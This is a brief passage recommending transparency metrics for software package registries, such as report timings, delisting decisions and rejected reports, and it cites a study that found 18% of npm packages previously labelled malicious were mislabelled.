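- The times of publication, first report, decision and delisting, to the minute where possible.
- Whether its own checks or an outsider found the problem.
- Downloads of the bad version before delisting, and any that continue from copies it controls.
- The number and age of reports that are still open.
- The number of reports it rejected, and how many removals it later reversed.

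Rejected reports need a separate count because labels are often wrong. Guo and colleagues report that experts rechecked 7,787 npm packages that earlier collections had labelled malicious and rejected 1,367 of them (18%).

A registry should also audit a random sample of listings that nobody has reported, and publish how many were bad and how long each bad one had been available.
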